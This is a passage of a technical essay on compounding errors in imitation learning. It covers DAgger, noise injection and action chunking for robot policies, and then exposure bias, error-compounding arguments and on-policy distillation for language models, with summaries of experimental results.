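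In other tasks, the expert cannot recover from the learner's mistake. If the car takes the wrong motorway exit in the first second and the next junction is two minutes away, even a perfect driver will earn no reward for the rest of the drive. The same is true of a robot that drops a glass. In these cases μ is about H, so μHε is no better than H²ε.

This argument adds little for tasks whose only reward is 1 for success. In these tasks μ is at most 1, but cloning already has a bound of Hε. DAgger's bound is smaller only if μ is well below 1, which would mean that the expert can usually still succeed after a wrong action.

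### Why the rounds settle down

The derivation assumes a policy with a low error rate on the states it reaches. It is not obvious that DAgger will find one, since each retrained policy reaches new states and could do badly there.

Ross and colleagues answer this with a result from online learning, which studies repeated prediction when the data may change in any way between rounds. Let ε_i(π) be the error of policy π on the states from round i. The policy used in round i has an error of ε_i(π̂_i) on its own states. A learning method has *no regret* if, over many rounds, the average of these errors comes down to the average error of the single policy in Π that fits all the rounds best. At least one policy in the series must do as well as the average, so its error on its own states is at most

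lowest average error in Π over all rounds + a term that shrinks with the number of rounds.

Retraining on the whole collection has no regret if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). Linear models with a standard penalty on large weights meet this condition, but deep networks do not. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theory requires on the order of μH rounds, which would be thousands for the car, but 20 rounds were plenty in the experiments.

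The guarantee requires some policy in Π to handle all the collected states reasonably well, though Π need not contain the expert's policy. A network too small to learn both ordinary driving and recovery would have a high error in every round.

Two earlier algorithms by Ross and Bagnell also train on states the learner reaches. *Forward training* learns a separate policy for each step. It trains the policy for step 1, runs it to see which states occur at step 2, asks the expert what to do in those states, and so on. This also achieves μHε, but the car would need 600 policies, and they would be of no use until all of them were trained.

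The other algorithm, SMILe, starts with the expert choosing every action, and in each round it moves a little of the expert's probability to a newly trained policy. If it moves a tenth of the expert's remaining share each time, the expert still chooses 12 per cent of the actions after 20 rounds. The final policy leaves the expert out and at every step picks at random among all the learned policies, including the poor ones from early rounds.

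### Kart racing and Mario

Ross and colleagues compared these methods in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart at a fixed speed around a track that floats in space. The kart can fall off at any point, and the game then puts it back in the middle of the track. Five times a second, the learned policy used a linear formula to calculate a steering value between −1 and 1 from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

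Cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert. Most of these laps were very similar and contained no recoveries from the kinds of mistakes the policy made. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The policy had the same simple form throughout, so the improvement came from the choice of training states.

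In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and calculate exactly what each move would lead to. The learned policy received only features of the last four screen images, Mario's condition and the last six actions. It used four linear classifiers, one each for pressing left, right, jump and speed. Each round added 5,000 labelled states. The score was the average distance covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

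Again, more demonstrations did not help the clone. It often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never included positions right next to an obstacle. When the learner was in control during data collection, it reached such positions, and training on labels for them taught it to get free. DAgger covered more distance than SMILe and a related method, SEARN, at every SEARN setting that Ross and colleagues tried. DAgger learned more slowly when β shrank by only a tenth per round, which left the expert still making 14 per cent of the choices in round 20.

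Both games suit DAgger well because a fall in the kart game causes only a brief delay, and the planner in Mario can label any state on request. The policies were also linear, so the results provide little evidence of how much a large network would gain.

### The price of asking

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists the strain on human supervisors, the extra computation, and the dangerous states a robot may visit as difficulties with training on the states the learner reaches. A driver who labels saved images has to choose a steering command without feeling the car respond. The images may also show situations the driver has never been in, such as a car at an angle across two lanes. Hesitant or inconsistent labels would make the training data worse.

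DAgger can be dangerous because it puts unfinished policies in control. On a simulated humanoid, it ran policies that earned 80 per cent less reward than the supervisor. A real robot running such policies may fall and break.

Later versions of the algorithm reduce the expert's work. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) mentions SafeDAgger, which asks for labels selectively, and HG-DAgger, in which a person intervenes when the policy goes wrong. Intervention avoids the problem of labelling from still images because the person is in control, but someone has to watch the robot and react in time.

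The benefit of the effort is less clear than the older theory suggested. For the car, Foster and colleagues give DAgger a guarantee of order μH log|Π|/n after n drives, and cloning with the log loss a guarantee of order H log|Π|/n. With μ = 6, DAgger's bound is six times as large. Both are upper bounds, so DAgger does not necessarily drive worse. But if the same policy is used at every step and Π contains the driver's policy, the horizon alone is no reason to prefer DAgger.

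If each step has its own policy, interaction can still help. Foster and colleagues also name two other possible benefits, which they consider understudied. One concerns how the learner represents policies, and the other is exploration. As an invented example of exploration, suppose a driver follows one of two sets of rules, which call for different actions in fog and in a lay-by that the driver never enters. The learner can tell from recordings which set the driver follows only if they include a foggy drive. A learner that can ask questions could pull into the lay-by once and ask what to do. The answer would identify the set of rules, so the learner would also know how to drive in fog.

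Interaction can also help if Π lacks the driver's policy. For example, the policy that takes the wrong slip road on 6 per cent of its drives, and then goes wrong at every step, has an error rate of only 0.01 per cent on the driver's recordings. On its own drives the rate is 6 per cent, which is easy to detect from the labels.

### Adding noise while the expert acts

The recordings can also include recoveries while the expert keeps control. If the computer occasionally replaces the driver's command with a random one, the car drifts, the driver steers back, and the recording contains the correction. ALVINN's shifted images served the same purpose but required a formula for the new steering direction, whereas here the car is actually out of position and the driver supplies the right command.

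Laskey and colleagues adjust the amount of noise to resemble the trained policy's errors, so that the expert practises recovering from mistakes of about the same size. On the humanoid, their noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent during data collection. When a robot had to grasp objects in clutter, it performed on average 62 per cent better than with plain cloning.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, showed that the noise can be fixed in size rather than adapted to the policy. They add random noise of size σ to the expert's continuous actions in only half of the demonstrations. The label is always the action the expert intended. Recording the executed action instead would teach the clone to imitate the noise, which had disastrous results in their experiments.

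The machine with the unknown wiring shows why noise helps. In that example, the average squared error of the clone for the wrong wiring equaled the variance of the deviation x, which was only 0.0001, so training may not correct the clone's mistake. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to the expert's actions raises both the variance of x and the clone's error to about 0.01, which makes the mistake easier to detect because the error is about a hundred times as large.

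A policy's mistakes affect the machine through its actions, just as the noise does. The noise therefore produces the largest deviations in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest, which is where the clone most needs examples.

Zhang and colleagues assume that disturbances die out when the expert is in control and that the machine and the policies are smooth. Their bound is then

trajectory error ≤ constant × (H/σ²) × error on the demonstrations.

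The trajectory error is the sum of the squared differences between the clone's and the expert's states and actions, capped at 1 per step. Without noise, the error can grow exponentially with H on such machines, whatever the training method. More noise improves the bound up to a limit set by how sharply the machine and policies can curve.

The noise-free half matters because noise can shift the average path, so a clone trained only on noisy runs may have few examples from the path it should follow. Zhang and colleagues construct two policies that one could distinguish from a single noise-free run, but very probably not from noisy runs.

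On HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, sufficiently large fixed noise worked about as well as DAgger and DART. On a humanoid, the two adaptive methods sometimes did worse, either because the learned policies performed poorly during data collection or because DART shaped the noise too aggressively. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots. Small disturbances also produce data only near the expert's path, so noise that moves the car half a metre sideways produces no images of the hard shoulder.

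Park and Lee try to teach recovery without new recordings. Their method slightly alters the robot's measured joint positions in existing demonstrations and trains the policy to predict the next 20 actions. Only the last ten have to match the demonstration, so the policy can use the first ten to return to the demonstrated movement in its own way.

Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each task. Their method raised average success rates by 6.7 to 11.8 percentage points. When they altered the positions but required all 20 actions to match, the rates changed by between −3.1 and +3.2 points. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because they report its best setting for each task, based on only 50 trial runs per task.

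### Predicting several actions at once

All six policies in that comparison predict a sequence of actions and carry it out before taking in a new observation. This technique, *action chunking*, is now standard in robotics. A plain clone that chose one action at a time succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of runs on the same tasks. If the lane-keeping policy issued its commands in chunks of ten, it would process one image a second instead of ten.

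According to the usual explanation, choosing actions in chunks reduces compounding because the policy makes fewer decisions. A 600-step drive with chunks of ten requires 60 decisions instead of 600, which gives the policy fewer chances to react badly to an unfamiliar state. The drawback is slower reactions. If a pedestrian steps into the road just after the policy has chosen a chunk, the car does not respond for one second.

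Zhang and colleagues give a different reason why chunks can help, which depends on the machine's stability. Suppose the true wiring is A, so the next deviation is 0.6x + u, but the clone has learned the expert's response for wiring B, u = 0.5x. If the clone observes x at every step, the deviation grows by 10 per cent per step.

Now let it plan a chunk of four actions. It expects wiring B to reduce the deviation to 0.1x after one step, 0.01x after two and so on, so it plans the actions 0.5x, 0.05x, 0.005x and 0.0005x. On the real machine, this happens:

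| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New observation at every step | x | 1.10x | 1.21x | 1.33x | 1.46x |
| One chunk of four actions | x | 1.10x | 0.71x | 0.43x | 0.26x |

The first action is equally wrong whether the clone executes a chunk of actions or observes the state before each one. But the later actions in the chunk are small, because the clone outputs them as if the first had already corrected the deviation, and the machine settles on its own. Repeated observation causes the trouble here because the clone's response to each new deviation makes it worse.

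Zhang and colleagues prove that chunks above a modest length keep the trajectory error within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, for any horizon. The policy has to execute the chunk, since predicting several actions and carrying out only the first does not limit the error in this way. The machine must also be stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms are, because a low-level controller pulls them towards each commanded position. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking made performance on it much worse.

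### Fewer decisions or older observations?

Two studies from August 2026 directly tested the usual explanation, that chunking works by reducing the number of decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so if the usual explanation were right, it should not share chunking's benefit.

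They trained networks to predict 20 actions and then used the same kind of network in different ways. The table shows average success rates (%) on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic. For the chunked and delayed policies, it gives the best chunk length or delay.

| Tasks | Current observation, one action | Chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay |
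|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the fixed delay did better than chunking, so making fewer decisions cannot explain the difference there. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that older observations help because errors have had less time to build up, so an image from half a second ago is more likely to resemble the demonstrations than the current one.

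They support this with two theorems for deterministic machines in which neither the dynamics nor the policy magnifies a difference by more than a factor of one per step in any single input. The first gives a task in which an ordinary clone with an error of ε loses at least order 2^H × ε. According to the second, chunks of length k and delays of length k both reduce the loss to at most order

(k + 1)^(H/k) × ε.

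For H = 20 and k = 10, the factor falls from about a million to 121. Chunking and delay have the same bound, although only chunking reduces the number of decisions. The theorem assumes the policy can predict the expert's actions k steps ahead with an error of at most ε. That assumption is reasonable for a robot arm in a room where little else moves, but not for a car among pedestrians.

In the human demonstrations, the best predictions of an action came from the observation ten steps earlier rather than the current one. People often pause, for instance between moving the robot's gripper to a drawer handle and pulling, and the image barely changes while they do. A policy cannot determine from the current image alone how long the robot has been waiting, but it can if it plans from an image before the pause.

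An expert is *non-Markovian* if its actions depend on more than the policy's current input. Non-Markovian behaviour did not fully explain why chunking helped, because chunking also helped in several tasks where the current observation predicted the human's actions just as well as an older observation did.

On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit. When Lazzati and colleagues then chose a new random delay at every step, the results came close to those of chunking but were about three points lower on Square and Tool Hang. On a real robot arm, with three tasks and 50 runs of each policy per task, random delays did as well as or better than chunking.

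Their explanation is that a chunked policy acts like an *ensemble*, a group of models whose errors partly cancel out. The policy has learned to predict each action from many past observations, and a fixed delay uses only one of these predictions. Combining several separately trained networks increased success on Transport further, from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent.

One result fits this explanation less well. Averaging the predictions from different delays gave a lower prediction error than chunking, but a success rate of only 42.2 per cent on Tool Hang. If combining predictions were all that mattered, averaging should have worked at least as well as picking one prediction at random. The delayed policies also failed to match chunking at 50 to 60 commands a second, where short runs of consecutive actions did matter.

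### Experts who remember more than the policy

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, emphasize the expert's memory more. Their policies always predicted 15 actions from the last two images, but carried out between 1 and 15 of them before the next observation. With human demonstrations, success was highest in all four simulated tasks when the policies carried out an intermediate number of actions. With demonstrations from a program that used only information available to the policy, it was best to observe again after every action, or nearly so.

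In a task where a robot screws a leg onto a table, longer execution became useful again after the program was given some human habits, such as pauses of varying length and repeated attempts to line up the leg. With short execution, the policy often kept lining up the leg without ever inserting it, because two images do not show how many attempts it has already made.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether reducing compounding errors would remove the need to execute several actions at a time. With only 100 demonstrations from the simple program, the best policy still executed four at a time. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations made only a slight difference. They then ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, each with 40 corrections. This fixed missed insertions, but the policies trained on human-like habits kept repeating their attempts, because the corrections came from an expert with the same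 habits. Collecting expert corrections in more states also does not give a policy an input it lacks.

These results conflict with a finding by Zhang and colleagues, who saw a clear benefit from chunking on Tool Hang even with a deterministic expert whose actions depended only on the current state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that compounding errors mattered more in that experiment because it used only 50 or 100 demonstrations. They also note that the expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and that discarding its failures may have made the remaining demonstrations depend on the past.

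The amount of data could also explain a disagreement about how well policies with a long history perform. Lazzati and colleagues, who used 50 demonstrations per task on Libero-90, say that such policies usually perform very poorly. Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more, and found that a history of 16 to 20 images removed the need for long execution in the table-leg task. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human habits, the best long-history policy succeeded in 93.2 per cent of runs, and the best two-image policy in 90.6 per cent.

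A long history can also lead the policy to copy past behaviour, as in the experiments on causal confusion, but Zeng and colleagues argue that more data and better network designs have reduced this problem. For several tasks, they gave the network one part that processed the two latest images for immediate control and another that processed the whole history for longer-range planning. During training, they randomly hid the first part's output so that the policy could not ignore the older images.

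Zeng and colleagues tested the approach on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. Policies given two images did best when they carried out eight actions at a time, succeeding in 75 and 80 per cent of runs. Policies given eight images did best with two actions at a time, succeeding in 90 and 85 per cent. With only 20 runs per setting, these differences could be due to chance, but in both tasks the policies with the longer history did best with fewer actions at a time, which is consistent with the simulations. Extending the history to 12 images lowered the best result to 75 per cent in each task, which they attribute to longer inputs needing more data.

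## Language models as next-token classifiers

A language model normally receives the whole text so far, while most robot policies receive only one or two recent images. The model's only action is to choose the next token. Rohatgi and colleagues treat text generation as a special case of imitation learning, in which each new state is the old one with the chosen token added at the end.

### Text as a trajectory

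Take the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" and the written answer "17 × 6 = 102". If every number and sign is one token, this example gives six state-action pairs:

| Step | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is 17 × 6? | 17 |
| 2 | What is 17 × 6? 17 | × |
| 3 | What is 17 × 6? 17 × | 6 |
| 4 | What is 17 × 6? 17 × 6 | = |
| 5 | What is 17 × 6? 17 × 6 = | 102 |
| 6 | What is 17 × 6? 17 × 6 = 102 | end of answer |

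The label set is the model's vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Supervised fine-tuning* is behavioural cloning: it trains a model on many prompts with written answers by minimising the log loss over the tokens of the answers. Nie (2026) stresses in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that the training states come from a fixed dataset, so they don't change as the model does. The earlier stage of training, on books and web pages, has the same objective, and the experts are the people who wrote those texts.

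These experts are inconsistent, since another writer might have answered "It's 102", and they often know things that the text does not mention. Because one network handles every step, the guarantee from Foster and colleagues would apply if that network could represent the writers' behaviour exactly. It probably cannot do so for text from the whole internet, in which case the order-H barrier for next-token objectives applies.

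Adding a token to a text has a deterministic result, whereas the result of a driving action also depends on things like wind and traffic. Developers can therefore generate as many of the model's own trajectories as they like, without a simulator or any danger. It is harder to find out what the model should have written in the states it reached.

The other difference is that the state keeps the whole history. If the model writes "17 × 6 = 112", the error stays in the text, but so do the 17 and the 6, and the model can still add "That is wrong, because 60 + 42 = 102". Recoverability μ is therefore small as long as the correction comes before anyone uses the answer. The correction comes too late if a grader accepts only the first number.

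Both advantages shrink when a language model operates other software. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as ordering several products and reporting the confirmation codes. The model does not control how the browser responds. A single page can also take thousands of tokens, so the agent receives only the latest page and its own earlier responses. Unless it copied a confirmation code into one of those responses, it can no longer see the code once the page changes.

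### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

During supervised fine-tuning, every state contains the reference answer up to that point, regardless of what the model would have written. At step 6 in the table, the model receives "102" even if it gave that token a probability of 1 per cent. This is called *teacher forcing*, and it is efficient because a transformer can process all the steps of an answer at once.

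When the model generates text, it receives its own previous tokens instead of the reference tokens it received in training. *Exposure bias* is the resulting mismatch between training and generation prefixes, which is the covariate shift of behavioural cloning. Scheduled sampling, a remedy from 2015, replaces some of the reference tokens with the model's own predictions during training.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analysed exposure bias as an imitation learning problem. They found that it makes errors accumulate, which lowers the quality of the generated text. They also examined why perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, fails to reveal this accumulation. Perplexity, like other held-out measures, covers only the expert's states.

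Language models have improved enormously since 2022, but the effect is still easy to find in weakened ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, reduced the precision of three models' weights from 16 bits to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits, which saves memory but damages the model. They then repaired the models with teacher forcing, using the probabilities of a full-precision model as targets. The table shows how much of the original score the repaired models kept on average:

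| Test | Tokens the original model writes | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | none | 86% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | about 130 | 56% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | about 130 | 59% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | about 410 | 27% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC23) | about 3,200 | 16% |

The models' scores fell more on tests where they had to write more, but these tests also differ in other ways. The competition problems are harder, and guessing can earn points in multiple choice. Before the repair, the low-precision models solved nothing on the other four tests but kept 56 to 76 per cent of their multiple-choice scores.

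The generated texts are better evidence. On 200 problems from MATH-500, 70 per cent of the smallest repaired model's answers ended in a repeating phrase, compared with 12 per cent of the original model's. The repaired model hit its token limit on 95 per cent of the problems and the original on 27 per cent. Their stopping rates were similar for the first few dozen tokens and diverged only later, as expected if errors compound.

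### Must accuracy fall exponentially?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that this kind of drift is a basic flaw of models that write one token at a time. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records the argument in LeCun's own words, from 2024. Each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is ε at every step and errors are independent, then

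P(correct answer) = (1 − ε)^H.

| ε | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the argument also assumes that the error rate is constant and that no error can be repaired. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) derives the same formula for a task with only one correct answer. Most prompts have many correct answers, so ε should be the rate of tokens that make the answer wrong, which are much rarer than tokens that differ from a reference.

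If errors are not independent, the chance of at least one error can be anywhere between ε and Hε, as it is for the car. For H = 100 and ε = 0.1 per cent, the model gets between 90 and 99.9 per cent of its answers completely right. The formula that assumes independence gives 90.5 per cent, close to the bottom of that range. A model that makes all its errors on a few unfamiliar topics will be near the top, and its success rate will hardly fall as answers get longer.

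The error rate isn't constant either. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) suggests that most of the risk lies in a few *key tokens*, which hold the text together over long distances. With k key tokens among n, its formula is

P(correct answer) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the other tokens each have an error rate of 0.001 per cent. The chance of a correct answer is then 81 per cent. It would also be 81 per cent if the same average risk were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens, so concentrating the risk in a few tokens does not help by itself. The effect of length depends on how many key tokens the longer answer contains. If the answer doubles in length and still has 20, the chance of success is 80 per cent. If it has 40, the chance drops to 66 per cent. A long proof probably contains more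 key decisions than a short one, so the chance of success would still fall with length, but more slowly.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the most clearly wrong, because models routinely revise what they have written. The forum thread *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* includes the objection that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, find the mistake and correct it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

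Miranda proposes testing whether a model with recovery fits real systems better. In this model, the text is either on track or off track, goes off track with probability ε at each step, and returns with probability r. In a long text, the chance of being on track approaches

r / (r + ε).

If a model makes an error with probability ε = 1 per cent at each token and corrects it with probability r = 10 per cent, it has no uncorrected error at 91 per cent of tokens, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or a million. This share falls to 50 per cent if r is 1 per cent, and to 9 per cent if r is 0.1 per cent. To keep the share high, the model has to correct errors much more readily than it makes them.

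An external checker, such as the program that verifies each step of a proof in the formal language Lean, can help limit compounding errors. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the checker catches every error, and the model may try each step up to three times. If the attempts are independent, all three fail on one step in a million, and a proof of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. In practice, a model that fails a step once is more likely to fail it again, so the benefit is smaller.

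*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still rules out recovery from errors, because it assumes that adding tokens to two texts can never bring them closer together. This assumption is reasonable if every token has to match a reference. But the paper also suggests judging code by the number of failed tests, and the assumption fits that measure badly because the next few lines of a program can turn a failed test into a passed one.

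The forum discussion also contains a version of LeCun's argument that doesn't depend on factual errors. Small differences between the model's text and human text add up. If the KL divergence is 0.001 per token, it reaches 10 after 10,000 tokens, which is typically enough for a statistical test to tell the two apart. The model is then continuing text unlike most of its training examples. The reply in the discussion is that text can make sense without being statistically identical to human text. Whether the model can continue its own text sensibly therefore has to be measured.

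### Do errors lead to more errors?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, first turned the formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of one half, the longest feasible task is about 69 steps at a step accuracy of p = 99 per cent, 690 at 99.9 per cent and 6,900 at 99.99 per cent. Once step accuracy is high, an improvement of less than one percentage point can therefore make a task ten times as long feasible, so the formula LeCun uses to predict failure also predicts rapid progress.

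A follow-up experiment tested whether step accuracy stays constant. Each model had a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total from the previous turn was wrong.

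All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent, they would have completed 15 turns without a mistake 86 per cent of the time. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, so assuming a constant error rate was too optimistic here.

Longer inputs alone could explain the decline. To test the effect of earlier errors separately, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attribute to input length. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, and it also occurred in larger models.

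They attribute this to training, which rewards predicting the most likely continuation. In human writing, a page with several wrong sums probably comes from a careless writer, so more wrong sums are likely. A model that has learned this pattern may continue its own mistakes, much as the parcel driver's clone treated its own random turns as evidence about the address.

In the same study, earlier mistakes did not affect thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models could also execute many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when answering directly, while its thinking counterpart R1 managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time at 2,100 steps, it would make one uncorrected error in about 3,000 steps. Thinking models have usually been trained by reinforcement learning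 on their own outputs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the additional tokens.

All these models are now more than a year old. Sinha and colleagues compared their formula with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which were then doubling about every seven months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR (November 2026) estimates that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens on such a task and succeeds half the time can make only about one uncorrected fatal error per 14,000 tokens, and it may well write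 far more than 10,000. Agents still fail more often on longer tasks, but the claim that long outputs are bound to fail has not held up.

### On-policy distillation

Developers can also train a model on its own prefixes. In *on-policy distillation*, a smaller model (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger model (the teacher) computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Agarwal and co-workers developed this approach in a 2024 paper on learning from self-generated mistakes. Their method mixes texts written by the student and the teacher.

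Write π_S for the student and π_T for the teacher. Ordinary distillation minimises KL(π_T ‖ π_S), the divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's, on states from the teacher's texts. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse, KL(π_S ‖ π_T), on states from the student's texts. The score for a token y in state s is

A = log π_T(y | s) − log π_S(y | s).

The update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. In this invented example, the student has made a mistake and then started to correct it:

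| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 112 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.4 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.1 |

The model becomes less likely to produce the wrong number, and less likely to continue as if that number were right. A dataset of correct answers might contain no examples in which "112" is followed by a correction.

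On-policy distillation divides the work between learner and expert as DAgger does. Nie compares common methods by where the states and the feedback come from:

| Method | Source of the states | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dataset | The reference token |
| Distillation on the teacher's texts | Teacher | The teacher's tokens or probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities or continuations |
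| Reinforcement learning | Model in training | A reward |
| DAgger | Learner | The expert's action |

DAgger also keeps all its earlier data, whereas on-policy distillation normally has the student write new answers for each update. The usual update treats each state as given, so it ignores the effect of a token on the states that follow. Because the teacher is a program, labelling a thousand tokens takes some computation instead of hours of a person's time.

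In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab promoted the method as giving denser feedback than reinforcement learning. A reward for a correct final answer gives only a few bits of information, however long the answer is, while a teacher gives feedback on every token.

*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with cloning on mathematics problems where the model could run Python code. The student was a version of Qwen3-4B that had already learned to use the tool and averaged 45.0 per cent over six tests.

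| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student after fine-tuning on the teacher's texts | Student after on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5 | 46.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.7 | not reported | 51.1 |

Cloning the teacher's texts improved the student by at most about one point, while on-policy distillation improved it by 6 to 10 points. The 30-billion-parameter teacher was by far the best at mathematics, but the student learned more from the 4-billion-parameter teacher.

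Chen and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to their low-precision models after the teacher-forced repair. For the smallest model, the share of MATH-500 answers that ended in a loop fell from 70 to 17 per cent, and accuracy rose from 10.4 to 24.2 per cent, close to the original model's 27.2 per cent. Across four models at both precisions, the share of the original MATH-500 score retained rose from 35 to 70 per cent. The same number of additional teacher-forced updates helped much less. But their method also rewards correct final answers, and the smallest model learned from a larger teacher, so the choice of prefixes accounts for only part of the gain.

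Nie found that a student trained by on-policy distillation can outperform a teacher weakened by excessive fine-tuning. The teacher's GSM8K score had fallen to 42.0 per cent, while the student scored 46.6. The base model scored 44.8 with no extra training, so much of the student's lead may be due to the teacher's decline. When the teacher was fine-tuned more gently, it and the student both scored 51.2. These were small experiments with a single 0.6-billion-parameter model.

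The results also depended on how the student learned from the teacher. In Nie's successful version, the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's text, and the student learned to predict them. A version that compared only next-token probabilities fell to 4.0 per cent.

### When the teacher continues unfamiliar text

DAgger's guarantee is about how often the learner agrees with the expert, so it is useful only if the expert chooses well in the states the learner reaches. A teacher model is also a trained network, and its predictions may be poor when it continues a half-finished solution full of the student's errors, because it would rarely have written such text itself.

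*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this by having a 4-billion-parameter teacher complete solutions that a 0.6-billion-parameter student had begun. The more of the solution the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, until it did little better than the student. A perfect teacher could discard the faulty work and start again if enough tokens were left, so the result suggests that this teacher often continues the student's faulty work instead. In training, feedback on only the first 30 per cent of each answer worked about as well as feedback on all of it, while feedback on only the last 30 per cent taught the student very little.

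Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this problem *reversed exposure bias* in *Backtracking When It Strays*. Part of their evidence is weak. They found that the student consistently gave its own tokens higher probabilities than the teacher did, but on average this is true of any two different models, because KL divergence is never negative. They also found that the teacher's predictions after the student's text differed more and more from its predictions after text the teacher wrote itself, but that could happen even if both texts were good and took different approaches. The test with completed solutions provides more direct evidence.

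Liao and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on the difference between the ideal training objective and the actual one:

difference ≤ Σ_t [2B × TV(student's states, training states) + teacher's average error on the training states]

Here TV is the total variation distance at step t, and B is the largest possible loss at one step. Training on the student's states makes the first term zero but can make the second large. Training on the teacher's states does the opposite.

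Their remedy is to reuse recordings of the teacher. The student receives the teacher's history up to some turn and writes only the next turn, and the teacher scores each token the student writes. Training selects turn t with probability proportional to 0.6ᵗ, so the fifth turn is chosen only 13 per cent as often as the first. With the three teachers in the table above, this raised the student's average score from 55.1 to 57.2, from 51.0 to 53.7 and from 51.1 to 52.5. It was also at least four times as fast per answer, because no code has to run during training. On tasks that required searching Wikipedia, the two methods scored almost the same, 40.5 and 40.6 per cent with the smallest teacher.

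Fine-tuning on the teacher's texts also uses the teacher's histories, but the student reached only 46.1 per cent with the smallest teacher. Most of the improvement on these problems therefore doesn't require training the student on its own earlier turns. It may come from letting the student write the current turn, from using the teacher's full probabilities, or from other differences in training.

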